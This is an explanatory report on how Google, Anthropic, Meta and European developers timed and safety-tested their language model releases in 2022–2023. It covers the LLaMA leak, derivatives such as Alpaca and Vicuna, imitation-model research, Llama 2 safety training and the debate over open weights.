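Google's Gemini Team describes its safety checks on the models in its technical report, *Gemini* (2023). One team at Google DeepMind assessed the models' likely benefits and harms, and an internal safety council reviewed its work. A separate team assessed each product before launch. Staff tested Gemini Advanced by using it themselves and trying to make it misbehave. For safety training, Google listed about 20 types of harm and collected prompts likely to provoke each. It found that safety training on text alone did not work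 for harmful requests that combined text with images, so it built a separate set of examples for those. This is a good reason to test a new kind of model from scratch, even when the developer has already tested its predecessors.

But the nine weeks were only partly a safety delay. Pichai and Hassabis said, in the same sentence that mentioned red-teaming, that Google was still refining Ultra through fine-tuning and human feedback, which also makes a model more useful. Before the launch, news stories had said that Google would postpone the whole unveiling until January, and SiliconANGLE (2023) suggested that the phased release might explain those stories. Google may have announced Ultra before finishing it. Pichai and Hassabis did not name the outside testers or say how long each would have, so it is unknown how much of the nine weeks was needed for outside testing.

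Google got much of the publicity for Gemini Ultra before releasing it. In December 2023, it announced that Ultra had beaten the best published results on 30 of 32 benchmarks. On one of these, an exam called MMLU that covers 57 subjects, Ultra scored 90.0%, against a previous best of 86.4%. To reach that score, the model worked through each question several times and gave the most common answer if enough of its attempts agreed. Most outsiders could not try Ultra until February 2024.

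Despite the checks, Google suspended the chatbot's ability to generate images of people early in 2024, after users found historical inaccuracies and bias in the results. The images came from a separate model, so the failure is little evidence of how well Google had tested Ultra as a language model. The fault was in the product people used, much as with Bing Chat a year earlier.

### What made waiting affordable

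Google held LaMDA back while no competitor had a popular chatbot. Its models still had known faults in March 2023, but waiting had become riskier for its business, and it released Bard over its own reviewers' objections. It delayed Bard's EU launch because a regulator with legal powers objected, but kept the chatbot running elsewhere. When it held back Gemini Ultra, it already had Gemini Pro on the market and could advertise Ultra's benchmark scores.

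These cases fit fairly well with the idea that Google delayed releases when it had little to lose by waiting or when someone outside the company could make a launch damaging. Another explanation, at least for Ultra, is that Google had learned from Bard and took more care with a more powerful model. Both could be true, and the evidence can't distinguish between them, because Google never had to decide whether to hold back its only competitive product while a rival gained users.

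Google may also have overestimated how much a longer wait would hurt it. Bard was late and started poorly, but *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) says that by May 2026 Google was reporting 900 million regular users for the chatbot, by then called Gemini, more than double the figure a year earlier. Google could put its chatbot into products that billions of people already used, an advantage few smaller developers have. In December 2025, according to Goldman (2025), Sam Altman sent OpenAI staff a "Code Red" memo about Google's progress, promising to release a new reasoning model the following week.

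## Anthropic: the delayed release of Claude

Google kept LaMDA to itself for commercial reasons. Anthropic, a San Francisco company with about 50 employees in mid-2022, said it withheld its first chatbot, Claude, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared that releasing it would set off a race. Amodei and six senior colleagues had resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year.

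### The decision to wait

Anthropic or Amodei has explained the decision at least three times. *Core views on AI safety*, an Anthropic essay dated 8 March 2023, says that the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic had since begun deploying Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller". The same passage says that the company generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up the field, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier abilities.

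Amodei put more weight on the race when he spoke to TIME magazine in 2024. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei wanted to continue internal safety testing and avoid triggering a contest to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said, but added that it was "not totally clear-cut". On a February 2026 podcast reported by NDTV, he said Anthropic had worried about starting an "arms race" that would leave too little time to build such systems safely.

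Perrigo dates the decision slightly later than Anthropic does, to summer 2022, just after training and about three months before ChatGPT. This may be because Anthropic finished pre-training in spring and fine-tuning in summer, but that is a guess. The wait until the general launch on 14 March 2023 was nine to twelve months by Anthropic's dating and about six and a half by Perrigo's. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it.

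All three explanations come from Anthropic's leadership and date from after ChatGPT had shown how popular a chatbot could be. An internal document from 2022 would be better evidence of the motive. A company of 50 people might also have struggled to run a mass-market chatbot, although Amodei has not offered this as a reason. But the explanations are compatible with one another, and Anthropic did have a working model to withhold. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* says the company gave selected outside researchers access to Claude from 2022, before selling it.

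### From closed alpha to public website

Claude reached the public gradually. Anthropic's launch announcement of 14 March, *Introducing Claude* (2023), describes a "closed alpha" lasting a few months, in which selected partners tried the model in their own products. One partner, the question-and-answer company Quora, offered Claude through its chat app Poe. The announcement quotes satisfied Poe users, so some members of the public had evidently used Claude before the official launch.

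From 14 March, other businesses and nonprofits could request access to Claude's chat page or programming interface. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same day. The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* called the timing unfortunate and said Claude's announcement got a bit lost.

Competition was probably not the only influence on the date. Anthropic was also raising large sums, which gave it good reason to show investors a product. It had received $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022, so it needed new backers. *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger* (Mollman, 2023) reported Google's investment in Anthropic on 4 February, two days before Google announced Bard. Fast Company Middle East cites the data company PitchBook, which valued Anthropic at $4.6 billion after a funding round on 9 March, the day after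 the essay.

Anthropic published little about how it had tested the first Claude. It wrote in the announcement that the alpha had allowed it to test the system carefully "in the wild", and that early customers found Claude much less likely to produce harmful outputs, but it included no test results. Anthropic may have tested Claude as thoroughly as OpenAI tested GPT-4, but it gave readers much less to check than OpenAI did in its system card.

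ARC, the nonprofit that tested GPT-4, also evaluated Anthropic's systems, according to Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*. The launch announcement doesn't mention ARC, and in the essay six days earlier Anthropic described independent evaluation as a plan for the near future. So evaluation by ARC was probably not yet a regular condition of release.

Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July, seventeen weeks after it launched Claude. Gizmodo reported that anybody could now try the chatbot on a website, whereas only a handful of users could access the earlier test version. Roose (2023), in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, described a nervous mood at the company's headquarters a few weeks before the release.

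This time Anthropic published a safety comparison, based on its own test. It gave each model a large set of harmful prompts, scored the answers automatically and regularly checked the scores by hand. In its announcement, Anthropic said Claude 2 was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses. The phrase is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If Claude 1.3 already answered harmlessly more than half the time, Claude 2 could not have doubled that rate, so Anthropic may have meant that harmful answers fell by half.

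On 26 July 2023, fifteen days after the release, Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, about testing models for abilities that matter to national security. The company's earlier published red-teaming had relied on crowdworkers hired online to provoke bad answers, who are unlikely to know whether a model's advice on a weapon would work.

Claude 2 probably finished training after Claude's launch in March, in which case Anthropic held it for less than four months before releasing it. By then ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard were all on the market, and Anthropic's stated reason for waiting in 2022 no longer applied.

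### Whether the wait slowed anyone else

Amodei said in 2026 that because Anthropic waited, "probably the world gained a few months". His estimate depends on how people would have reacted to Claude in 2022. If its release had caused the same rush as ChatGPT's, the race would have begun about three months earlier (if Claude was ready in late summer) or six to nine months earlier (if it was ready in spring). If few people had noticed a chatbot from a small, little-known company, ChatGPT would still have started the race on 30 November, and waiting would have gained no time.

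The gain was therefore between zero and nine months, and Amodei's figure is only one plausible value in that range. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Google slowed down because Anthropic did. After 30 November, waiting could no longer prevent the race from starting, so the last fifteen weeks of waiting mainly delayed Anthropic's own product.

The cost to Anthropic is also uncertain but was probably large. Perrigo puts it at billions of dollars, and Amodei thinks the company "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". Anthropic recovered well enough that investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*.

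Amodei has compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. For AI developers, staying silent means holding a model back, and betrayal means releasing it early. Anthropic held Claude back until after OpenAI had released the first comparable chatbot, whereas a player in the textbook game would have released it at once.

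If every company adopts this policy of waiting until its model is no longer far ahead of public ones, a single release by the least cautious developer allows the rest to follow. The gap that Anthropic cited in March 2023 had narrowed largely because OpenAI had released ChatGPT to millions of people.

### The argument for competing

Anthropic says that a major reason it exists is to do safety research on frontier models. In the essay, Anthropic argues that smaller models are not enough, because some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only with capable models. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help people judge the answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic used to train Claude, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written set of principles. Researchers also need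 to learn whether a method that works on one generation of models still works on the next. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need experiments on large models to prove it.

Anthropic adds that buying access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need to examine the model's inner workings and retrain it. ARC, for example, could not fine-tune GPT-4, which limited its findings. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found millions of "features", combinations of artificial neurons that each represent a concept, inside a version of Claude, and changed its behaviour by switching them on and off. A customer who could only send text to Claude could not have done that experiment.

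But these are reasons to train a frontier model, and they don't show that a company must sell it. In 2022 Anthropic used Claude for safety research for months without releasing it to the public. The case for release depends much more on money and influence.

Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and predicted that frontier models in 2024 would cost about $1 billion. A laboratory with no customers could not afford to train the models it wanted to study for long, unless a government or a long-term donor funded it.

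Anthropic argues that a successful, careful company can set standards that others copy, which it calls a "race to the top". Its main example is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which promised to withhold models above certain levels of capability until the company had adequate safeguards. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies "all followed suit" within months.

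OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies after Anthropic, so the order of events supports Amodei's account. However, governments were also pressing the companies. Anthropic and other developers had already made commitments at the White House in July 2023 that included internal and external security testing. Rivals might have written their policies without Anthropic's example, perhaps later or in weaker terms.

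### The pressure on other developers

Some critics accept that Anthropic does important safety research but say that its frontier models increase the pressure on other developers. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) attributes this pressure to economies of scale and the advantages of entering early. Training a model is expensive but serving each additional user is cheap, so average costs fall as a company grows. Early entrants can also gain a lasting advantage if they keep spending on products and distribution. Each company therefore wants to make the next jump in capability itself and sell it quickly. This competition may lead companies to deploy sooner and invest less in safety.

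On this view, Anthropic's good intentions don't change its effect on competitors. OpenAI loses the same revenue whether a customer moves to a cautious company or a reckless one.

Vipra and Korinek recommend keeping the market open to new companies and regulating the most capable models for quality and safety. Developers in a concentrated market might take more account of accidents and misuse, but concentration could also raise prices, give a few companies more economic power and leave much of the economy dependent on the same few models. If regulators enforced a minimum standard of testing, a new competitor would have less opportunity to gain an advantage by testing less. Anthropic and its American rivals faced no such standard in 2023.

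Anthropic recognised the problem in its essay, writing that it must make every effort to keep safety research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology, and called this a difficult trade-off. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, found this unpersuasive. He complained that the company had not discussed how its actions would affect other laboratories, or the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, who would all be under enormous pressure to accelerate. The essay does mention competitive races in general terms, but Matuschak is right that Anthropic did not try to estimate its own contribution to them.

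Anthropic's legal structure is part of its answer to competitive pressure. Its board is allowed to weigh the company's public mission against investors' returns, and a trust whose members own no shares appoints some of the directors. In mid-2024 the trust chose one of the five directors, and it was due to choose a majority by November. This structure might help the company turn down a profitable but dangerous release, but it doesn't reduce the pressure that Claude puts on OpenAI or Google.

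In March 2023 that pressure was probably slight, because few people could use Claude and GPT-4 got most of the attention. The objection became much stronger in early 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. Anthropic had justified its first release by saying that Claude was no longer far ahead of public systems. It could not say the same of a model that took the lead, though it had never presented waiting for the gap to narrow as a permanent rule.

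### The fundraising document

About four weeks after the essay appeared, the news site TechCrunch reported on documents that Anthropic had prepared for investors. According to the report, as quoted by VentureBeat, the company hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years "to take on rival OpenAI" and enter more than a dozen industries. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) adds that Anthropic planned to build a model called "Claude-Next" within 18 months. The model would cost a billion dollars and be ten times more powerful than existing models.

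The plan may have been to keep up with the field rather than leap ahead of it. In a footnote to the essay, Anthropic guessed that the computing used to train the largest models would grow about a thousandfold in five years, which at a steady rate is roughly eightfold in 18 months. If "ten times more powerful" referred to computing, which is unclear, Claude-Next would have been only slightly ahead of the trend Anthropic expected.

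In the essay, Anthropic presented large models mainly as something it needed for safety research, while its pitch to investors emphasized a rivalry with OpenAI and a large commercial market. Some bravado is normal in a pitch deck, and both descriptions could be sincere. The difference still matters, because investors who funded a challenger to OpenAI would expect Anthropic to compete, and another long delay like the one in 2022 would be harder to explain to them.

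In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, close to the whole target. This gave Anthropic a second major technology company as an investor, alongside Google, which already owned an estimated 10% (Fortune, 2023).

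## Meta: LLaMA and the models built on it

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not release the weights of their best models. Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA models to outside researchers on 24 February 2023. A week later someone posted them online for anyone to download, and by the end of March university groups had turned LLaMA into chatbots for a few hundred dollars each.

### What Meta released

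Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and company laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta decided applications case by case. The licence did not allow commercial use. Meta argued that few people could afford to train or run large models, so few could study why they produce biased, toxic or false text. BigDATAwire's *Meta Releases LLaMA Foundation Language Models to Researchers* (2023) quoted Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, as writing that Meta was "committed to this open model of research".

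There is little evidence that a competitor's launch determined when Meta released LLaMA. It came out between the announcement of Bard and the release of GPT-4, but Meta had also shared earlier language models with researchers. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) estimate in *LLaMA* that developing the models occupied 2,048 graphics chips (GPUs) for about five months. The work therefore probably began around September 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

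Meta AI's *LLaMA Model Card* dates the training to between December 2022 and February 2023, so Meta released the models at most a little over three weeks after finishing them. The gap for GPT-4 was about seven months.

The published safety tests were all automatic benchmarks. In the largest, LLaMA completed about 100,000 opening phrases, and a separate program scored the results for toxicity from 0 to 1. The 65-billion-parameter model averaged 0.128. When the prompt asked for a polite and respectful completion, the average rose slightly to 0.141. Other tests measured stereotypes and truthfulness. Touvron and colleagues wrote that these evaluations were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks", and they reported no tests of whether LLaMA could help with fraud, malware or weapons.

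### Why a small model was enough

LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks. It scored 46.9% on the MMLU exam, against 43.9% for GPT-3. It was far ahead on a set of yes-or-no reading questions (78.1% against 60.5%) and slightly behind on a test of physical common sense. But GPT-3 dated from 2020, and OpenAI reported an MMLU score of 70% for GPT-3.5, so LLaMA-13B was still well short of the models behind ChatGPT.

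Meta got this result by training small models on far more text than was usual. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind had worked out how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute. They recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens (pieces of words). But Touvron and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model kept improving even after a trillion tokens.

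By a standard approximation, training a model takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and generating each token afterwards takes about 2N. The 10-billion-parameter model needs about 1.2 × 10²² operations to train, and the 7-billion-parameter model needs about 4.2 × 10²², 3.5 times as many. But the smaller model needs 30% fewer operations for each token it generates, so a company that serves millions of people can save more computation in use than the extra training required.

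The trade-off is even better for someone who downloads the weights, because Meta has already paid for the training and they only need a machine that can hold the model. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 would fill about 350 gigabytes of memory and LLaMA-7B about 14. Touvron and colleagues ran LLaMA-13B on a single GPU.

### The leak

On Friday 3 March somebody posted a download link for LLaMA on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The files circulated as torrents, which people download from one another's computers, so Meta had no single server it could shut down to stop the spread.

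Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked about it for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The company said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy. It also seems to have sent takedown requests. The code-sharing site GitHub told one user that Meta considered the posted model a breach of copyright, and that user's page went offline, but the torrents remained.

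Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all" because most of the public still had no approved access to LLaMA, but any malicious person who looked could find it. He was right about the immediate situation, though hobbyists found the model just as easily.

Developers soon had LLaMA running on modest hardware. Willison tracked the progress in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. A free program called llama.cpp could run a version of LLaMA-7B with each weight rounded to four bits, which cuts the memory it needs from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. On 11 March a developer reported running it on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card, at ten seconds per token. Two days later another developer had it running on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds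 per token, and by 14 March an older phone was generating one token a second.

### How Stanford made Alpaca

LLaMA predicts the next word and often fails to follow instructions. A user who types a question may get back more questions. On 13 March, seventeen days after Meta's announcement, a Stanford group published a version that behaved like an assistant. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, describe the process:

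1. They started from LLaMA-7B, whose pre-training had taken Meta 82,432 GPU-hours.
2. They took 175 instructions with answers, which people had written for an earlier project called Self-Instruct.
3. They showed examples from this set to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI sold through its programming interface, and had it write more in the same style. This gave them 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500.
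4. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on those examples. This took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.
5. Five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

Fine-tuning Alpaca took 24 GPU-hours, about 1/3,400 of what Meta had used to pre-train the same model. The well-known price of under $600 is fair for the last step, but it leaves out Meta's pre-training, which was nearly all the computing behind Alpaca, and OpenAI's work on the model that wrote the examples.

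The Stanford researchers followed Meta's research licence and asked the company before sharing Alpaca's weights, so the project might well have happened without the leak. They immediately published the data, the code and a public demo. Stanford later released a "weight diff", a file of the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's. Adding it to LLaMA's weights produces Alpaca's, so the file is useless without LLaMA.

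### Vicuna and the openly licensed models

Alpaca's method was easy to vary. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), published on 30 March by researchers from several universities, describes fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training took a day on eight GPUs and cost around $300.

LMSYS had GPT-4 grade the answers to 80 questions. Vicuna scored 638 points and ChatGPT 693, the source of the widely repeated claim that Vicuna had "90% of ChatGPT's quality". The Vicuna team called the test "fun and non-scientific" and noticed that GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and code.

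Companies couldn't freely build products on these models because LLaMA's licence prohibited commercial use and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competitors. Several developers avoided the first restriction by pre-training new models and allowing commercial use. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI made Pythia, a family of models meant partly for studying how abilities develop during training. The chip company Cerebras made Cerebras-GPT, the startup MosaicML made MPT, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi made Falcon.

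| Date in 2023 | Model | Origin | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | LLaMA, up to 65 billion parameters | Newly pre-trained | No |
| 13 March | Alpaca 7B | Derivative of LLaMA | No |
| 28 March | Cerebras-GPT, up to 13 billion | Newly pre-trained | Yes |
| 30 March | Vicuna 13B | Derivative of LLaMA | No |
| Early April | Koala 13B | Derivative of LLaMA | No |
| Early April | Pythia, up to 12 billion | Newly pre-trained | Yes |
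| By 19 April | LLaVA | Derivative of Vicuna | No |
| 5 May | MPT-7B | Newly pre-trained | Yes |
| Late May | Falcon-40B | Newly pre-trained | Yes |
| 22 June | MPT-30B | Newly pre-trained | Yes |

LLaVA could answer questions about pictures. Willison (2023) described it as a combination of Vicuna, which was derived from LLaMA, and an existing vision model. Its abilities and faults could come from LLaMA, the ChatGPT conversations used to train Vicuna, the vision model, or LLaVA's own training data, which came from GPT-4.

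The new models did not generally outperform LLaMA. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports MMLU scores of 55.4% for Falcon-40B and 46.9% for MPT-30B, compared with 57.8% for the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA. MPT-7B scored 26.8%, barely better than guessing among four answers, but it beat LLaMA-7B at programming. These comparisons come from Meta, which competed with both developers, although it used the higher of its own measurement and the published score. The new models' main advantage in the spring of 2023 was that businesses were allowed to use them.

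### What the derivatives had learned

Alpaca's narrow win and Vicuna's 92% are both based on judgements of which answer looked better. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined what such judgements miss. Most of the team had built Koala that spring, so they were testing an approach they had used.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" tested models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. About 70 paid workers compared the imitation answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated around 70% of them as good as ChatGPT's or better, which is consistent with the reports on Alpaca and Vicuna.

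The scores on factual questions were very different. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned one version of each model on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations and another on about 6,000 invented questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of short questions whose answers are in Wikipedia.

| Accuracy on Natural Questions | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA before fine-tuning | 17% | 20% |
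| After broad ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| After examples similar to the test | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31%. Broad imitation made both models less factually accurate, and adding more conversations did not help. The larger base model did better in every row.

The models had meanwhile learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the imitation's was wrong throughout. The paid workers, who had no special knowledge and limited time, often missed such errors.

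Gudibande and colleagues favour the explanation that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, and that light fine-tuning only changes how it presents that knowledge. They tested models only up to 13 billion parameters and used only the simplest kind of fine-tuning. They acknowledge that learning from a stronger model's feedback, instead of copying its answers, might work better. But the evidence is strong for models like Alpaca and Vicuna, which made a ChatGPT-like manner available to many more people without matching ChatGPT's knowledge.

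The exception was a small, cheap dataset of 6,000 trivia examples, which closed about a third of the 7B model's gap to ChatGPT on trivia and more than half of the 13B model's. The experiment didn't cover any dangerous subjects, but the result matters for safety because a test of a model's general ability would reveal little about what someone could do with it after narrow training.

### Testing models that nobody can recall

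The Stanford Hashimoto Group's *Alpaca Model Card* dates Alpaca's training to March 2023, so it was released less than two weeks after it was trained. Alpaca's developers wrote that they had "not designed adequate safety measures" and that the model was not ready for general use. It invented facts more often than text-davinci-003 did and would write fluent misinformation on request.

Taori and colleagues protected Alpaca's public demonstration with OpenAI's content filter and a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that helps others recognise the model's text. They knew that neither would work for anyone who ran the model privately. They released the recipe anyway, reasoning that academics needed a model they could study and that, once people knew such a simple recipe worked, the code and data added little risk. They later closed the demonstration because of hosting costs and the filter's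 weakness. LMSYS released Vicuna's weights immediately and admitted that it had not optimised the model enough to guarantee safety.

A developer that runs its own model can correct it after release, for example by retraining it to refuse a request it used to answer. If the developer releases the weights openly, testing before release is its last chance to find faults while it can still change every copy. Outsiders may well find a fault sooner because more people can look for it, but anyone who prefers the faulty version can keep it.

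Test results for a model also do not reliably apply to its derivatives. Alpaca could follow instructions that LLaMA could not, and LLaVA could process images. Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up some of its refusals and produced less toxic text. But someone else could delete the refusals from the same dataset before training.

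No outside group could have tested every LLaMA derivative in the spring of 2023. It would be more practical to test the base model thoroughly, including versions fine-tuned by the testers for harmful tasks. If most of a derivative's knowledge comes from its base, this would cover much of the risk in advance. But such testing takes time before release, and Meta had allowed at most a few weeks for LLaMA.

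### The senators' letter

Two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg on 6 June. They said Meta had apparently "failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" and should have expected the leak (US Senate, 2023). They compared LLaMA's thin documentation with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. They also said that ChatGPT refused to write a note from a person pretending to be someone's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it.

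LLaMA had not been trained to refuse anything, so the comparison is between a raw model and a finished product. This defends Meta's engineers more than it defends the release, because the raw model was what people could download. The senators were less accurate about Alpaca. They wrote that Stanford had taken it down for giving incorrect and troubling answers, whereas Taori and colleagues cited cost and the filter, and said the demonstration had largely served its purpose.

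In their letter, the senators asked Meta to say by 15 June how many researchers had received the weights, who had considered the risk of a leak, and whether the company could have offered access through an interface or a closed testing environment instead. Zuckerberg declined to comment to the press beyond reaffirming a commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Several experts argued in the article that the letter endangered open-source AI.

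### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, six weeks after the letter, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. This time the public could download the weights, and most businesses could use them. According to a copy of Meta's model card in Mintlify's *Model Details*, training ran from January to July 2023. Safety work went on during those months, but any tests of the final version must have taken place in the days or weeks before release.

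Meta did much more safety work on Llama 2 than it had on LLaMA. It trained a chat version, Llama 2-Chat, on adversarial prompts about crime, hateful behaviour and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. Workers wrote prompts meant to provoke a bad answer and picked the safest of several replies, and Meta used their choices for the same kind of reinforcement learning that OpenAI had applied to GPT-4. Meta had about 100,000 safety examples and 900,000 helpfulness examples. The model wrote a scam email asking for $10,000 before this stage but refused to do so afterwards.

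In the final comparison, human raters judged how Llama 2-Chat and its competitors answered about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Touvron and colleagues warned that the judging standards probably favoured Meta's models. They tested only in English and told developers to run their own safety tests for each application.

Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model but delayed its release for "lack of time to sufficiently red team". Developers rarely give insufficient testing time as the reason for a delay. Meta still released the other sizes in July, which shows that it put keeping that date ahead of releasing every size together.

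Anyone with the weights could avoid the chat model's safeguards, because Meta also published the base models, which had no safety training. On one automatic test, the 70-billion-parameter base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the largest LLaMA. Meta had chosen not to filter toxic writing out of the training data, arguing that the base model would then be better at tasks such as detecting hate speech and would need fewer examples to learn safe behaviour later. That makes sense if users do the safety training, as Meta told them to, but a spammer has no reason to do it.

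### The dispute over open weights

Meta argued in July that open release, "when done safely", would benefit society. Its case is partly economic, since other groups need not repeat the 3.3 million GPU-hours of pre-training that Llama 2 took. On research, Anthropic's reasons for training its own frontier models also support Meta's case, because they depend on seeing inside a model and retraining it, which outsiders could do with LLaMA but not with GPT-4. Blumenthal and Hawley conceded the benefit to research, and added that a field closed to newcomers would entrench the largest companies.

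*Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that bad actors would use the leaked weights while honest researchers obeyed the licence and went without, as the Stanford team did when it held back Alpaca's weights. It argued for more openness because earlier open models had done much more good than harm "so far". This is a good argument against half-open releases like LLaMA's, but it doesn't settle whether Meta should have opened the weights or offered supervised access on its own computers. Supervised access would have allowed many of the same experiments but left Meta to decide who could do them.

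Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the opposite view in remarks quoted by CyberScoop. He wrote that nobody fully knew what these models could do, so each wide release was another gamble. He also thought Meta was using open access to distinguish itself from its rivals, and feared a "race to the bottom" towards ever wider release. Clark had an interest too, since Anthropic sold access to a closed model. But Meta's commercial motive is plausible, and other companies also adopted open weights, including Mistral in Paris later that year. Llama 2 was only partly open. The OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, found that Meta had published no training code and no details of the training data.

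LLaMA was a fairly weak model by later standards. Epoch AI's *LLaMA-13B* page gives it 85 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 45 below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by mid-2026 it ranked 225th of 240 models. The misuse that the senators could document by June 2023 was also modest, such as people automating their conversations on Tinder. LLaMA's record therefore gives some support to those who thought the early alarm excessive, but it can't show that releasing the weights of a much stronger model would be equally safe.

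## European developers: Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Stability AI

Several of LLaMA's developers left Meta for Mistral AI, a company founded in Paris in April 2023. Five months later, Mistral released a small language model that outperformed a Meta model with nearly twice as many parameters. It made the weights freely available and published no safety tests with them. That autumn, Mistral also argued against binding European rules for foundation models.

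### The developers before Mistral

The largest early European project was BigScience, which built BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters and training text in 46 human languages. The company Hugging Face launched the project with support from the French state, according to CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*. The project was only partly European. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, with the largest group coming from the United States. A French public grant paid for the computing, about 1.08 million GPU-hours on a state-owned supercomputer.

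BLOOM's training ended on 6 July 2022, according to Weights & Biases' *BLOOM*, and the project released the weights six days later. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) gives the aim as letting universities, nonprofits and small companies study a kind of model that only a few industrial laboratories could fully access. BLOOM was not a response to the competition that followed ChatGPT, which was released four months later.

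Aleph Alpha, a company in Heidelberg, sold access to its Luminous models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters. It did not release the weights, and it marketed the models to governments and large firms that wanted to keep their data in Europe. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding, although part of that was research money and orders, not equity.

Stability AI, based in London, was best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. On 19 April 2023 it released early "alpha" versions of a language model, StableLM, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Anyone could download the weights, and the licence for the base models allowed commercial use.

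Stanford HAI's count of 21 notable EU models for 2023 excludes models built only in London, such as those by Stability AI or Google DeepMind, because Britain left the EU in 2020. Its count of one French foundation model for that year is also hard to reconcile with Mistral's two releases. The database either omits one or lists both as a single model.

### How Mistral built a model in five months

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral on 28 April 2023. By mid-June they had raised €105 million, reportedly the largest seed round in European history, according to VentureBeat. They released Mistral 7B on 27 September.

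The work itself took less time than that. Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) describes "three months of intense work", during which the company also hired its team and built its training software and data pipeline. Pre-training must have taken only part of the summer, but Mistral did not publish the dates.

Mistral's founders included Mensch, who came from DeepMind, and Lample, who had led the development of LLaMA, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI releases open-source language model with 7B parameters* (2023). The technical paper, *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), lists eighteen authors. At least seven of them had already helped build a large language model whose weights outsiders could obtain. Four, including Lample and Lacroix, had co-written Meta's LLaMA paper, and another three had been major contributors to BLOOM.

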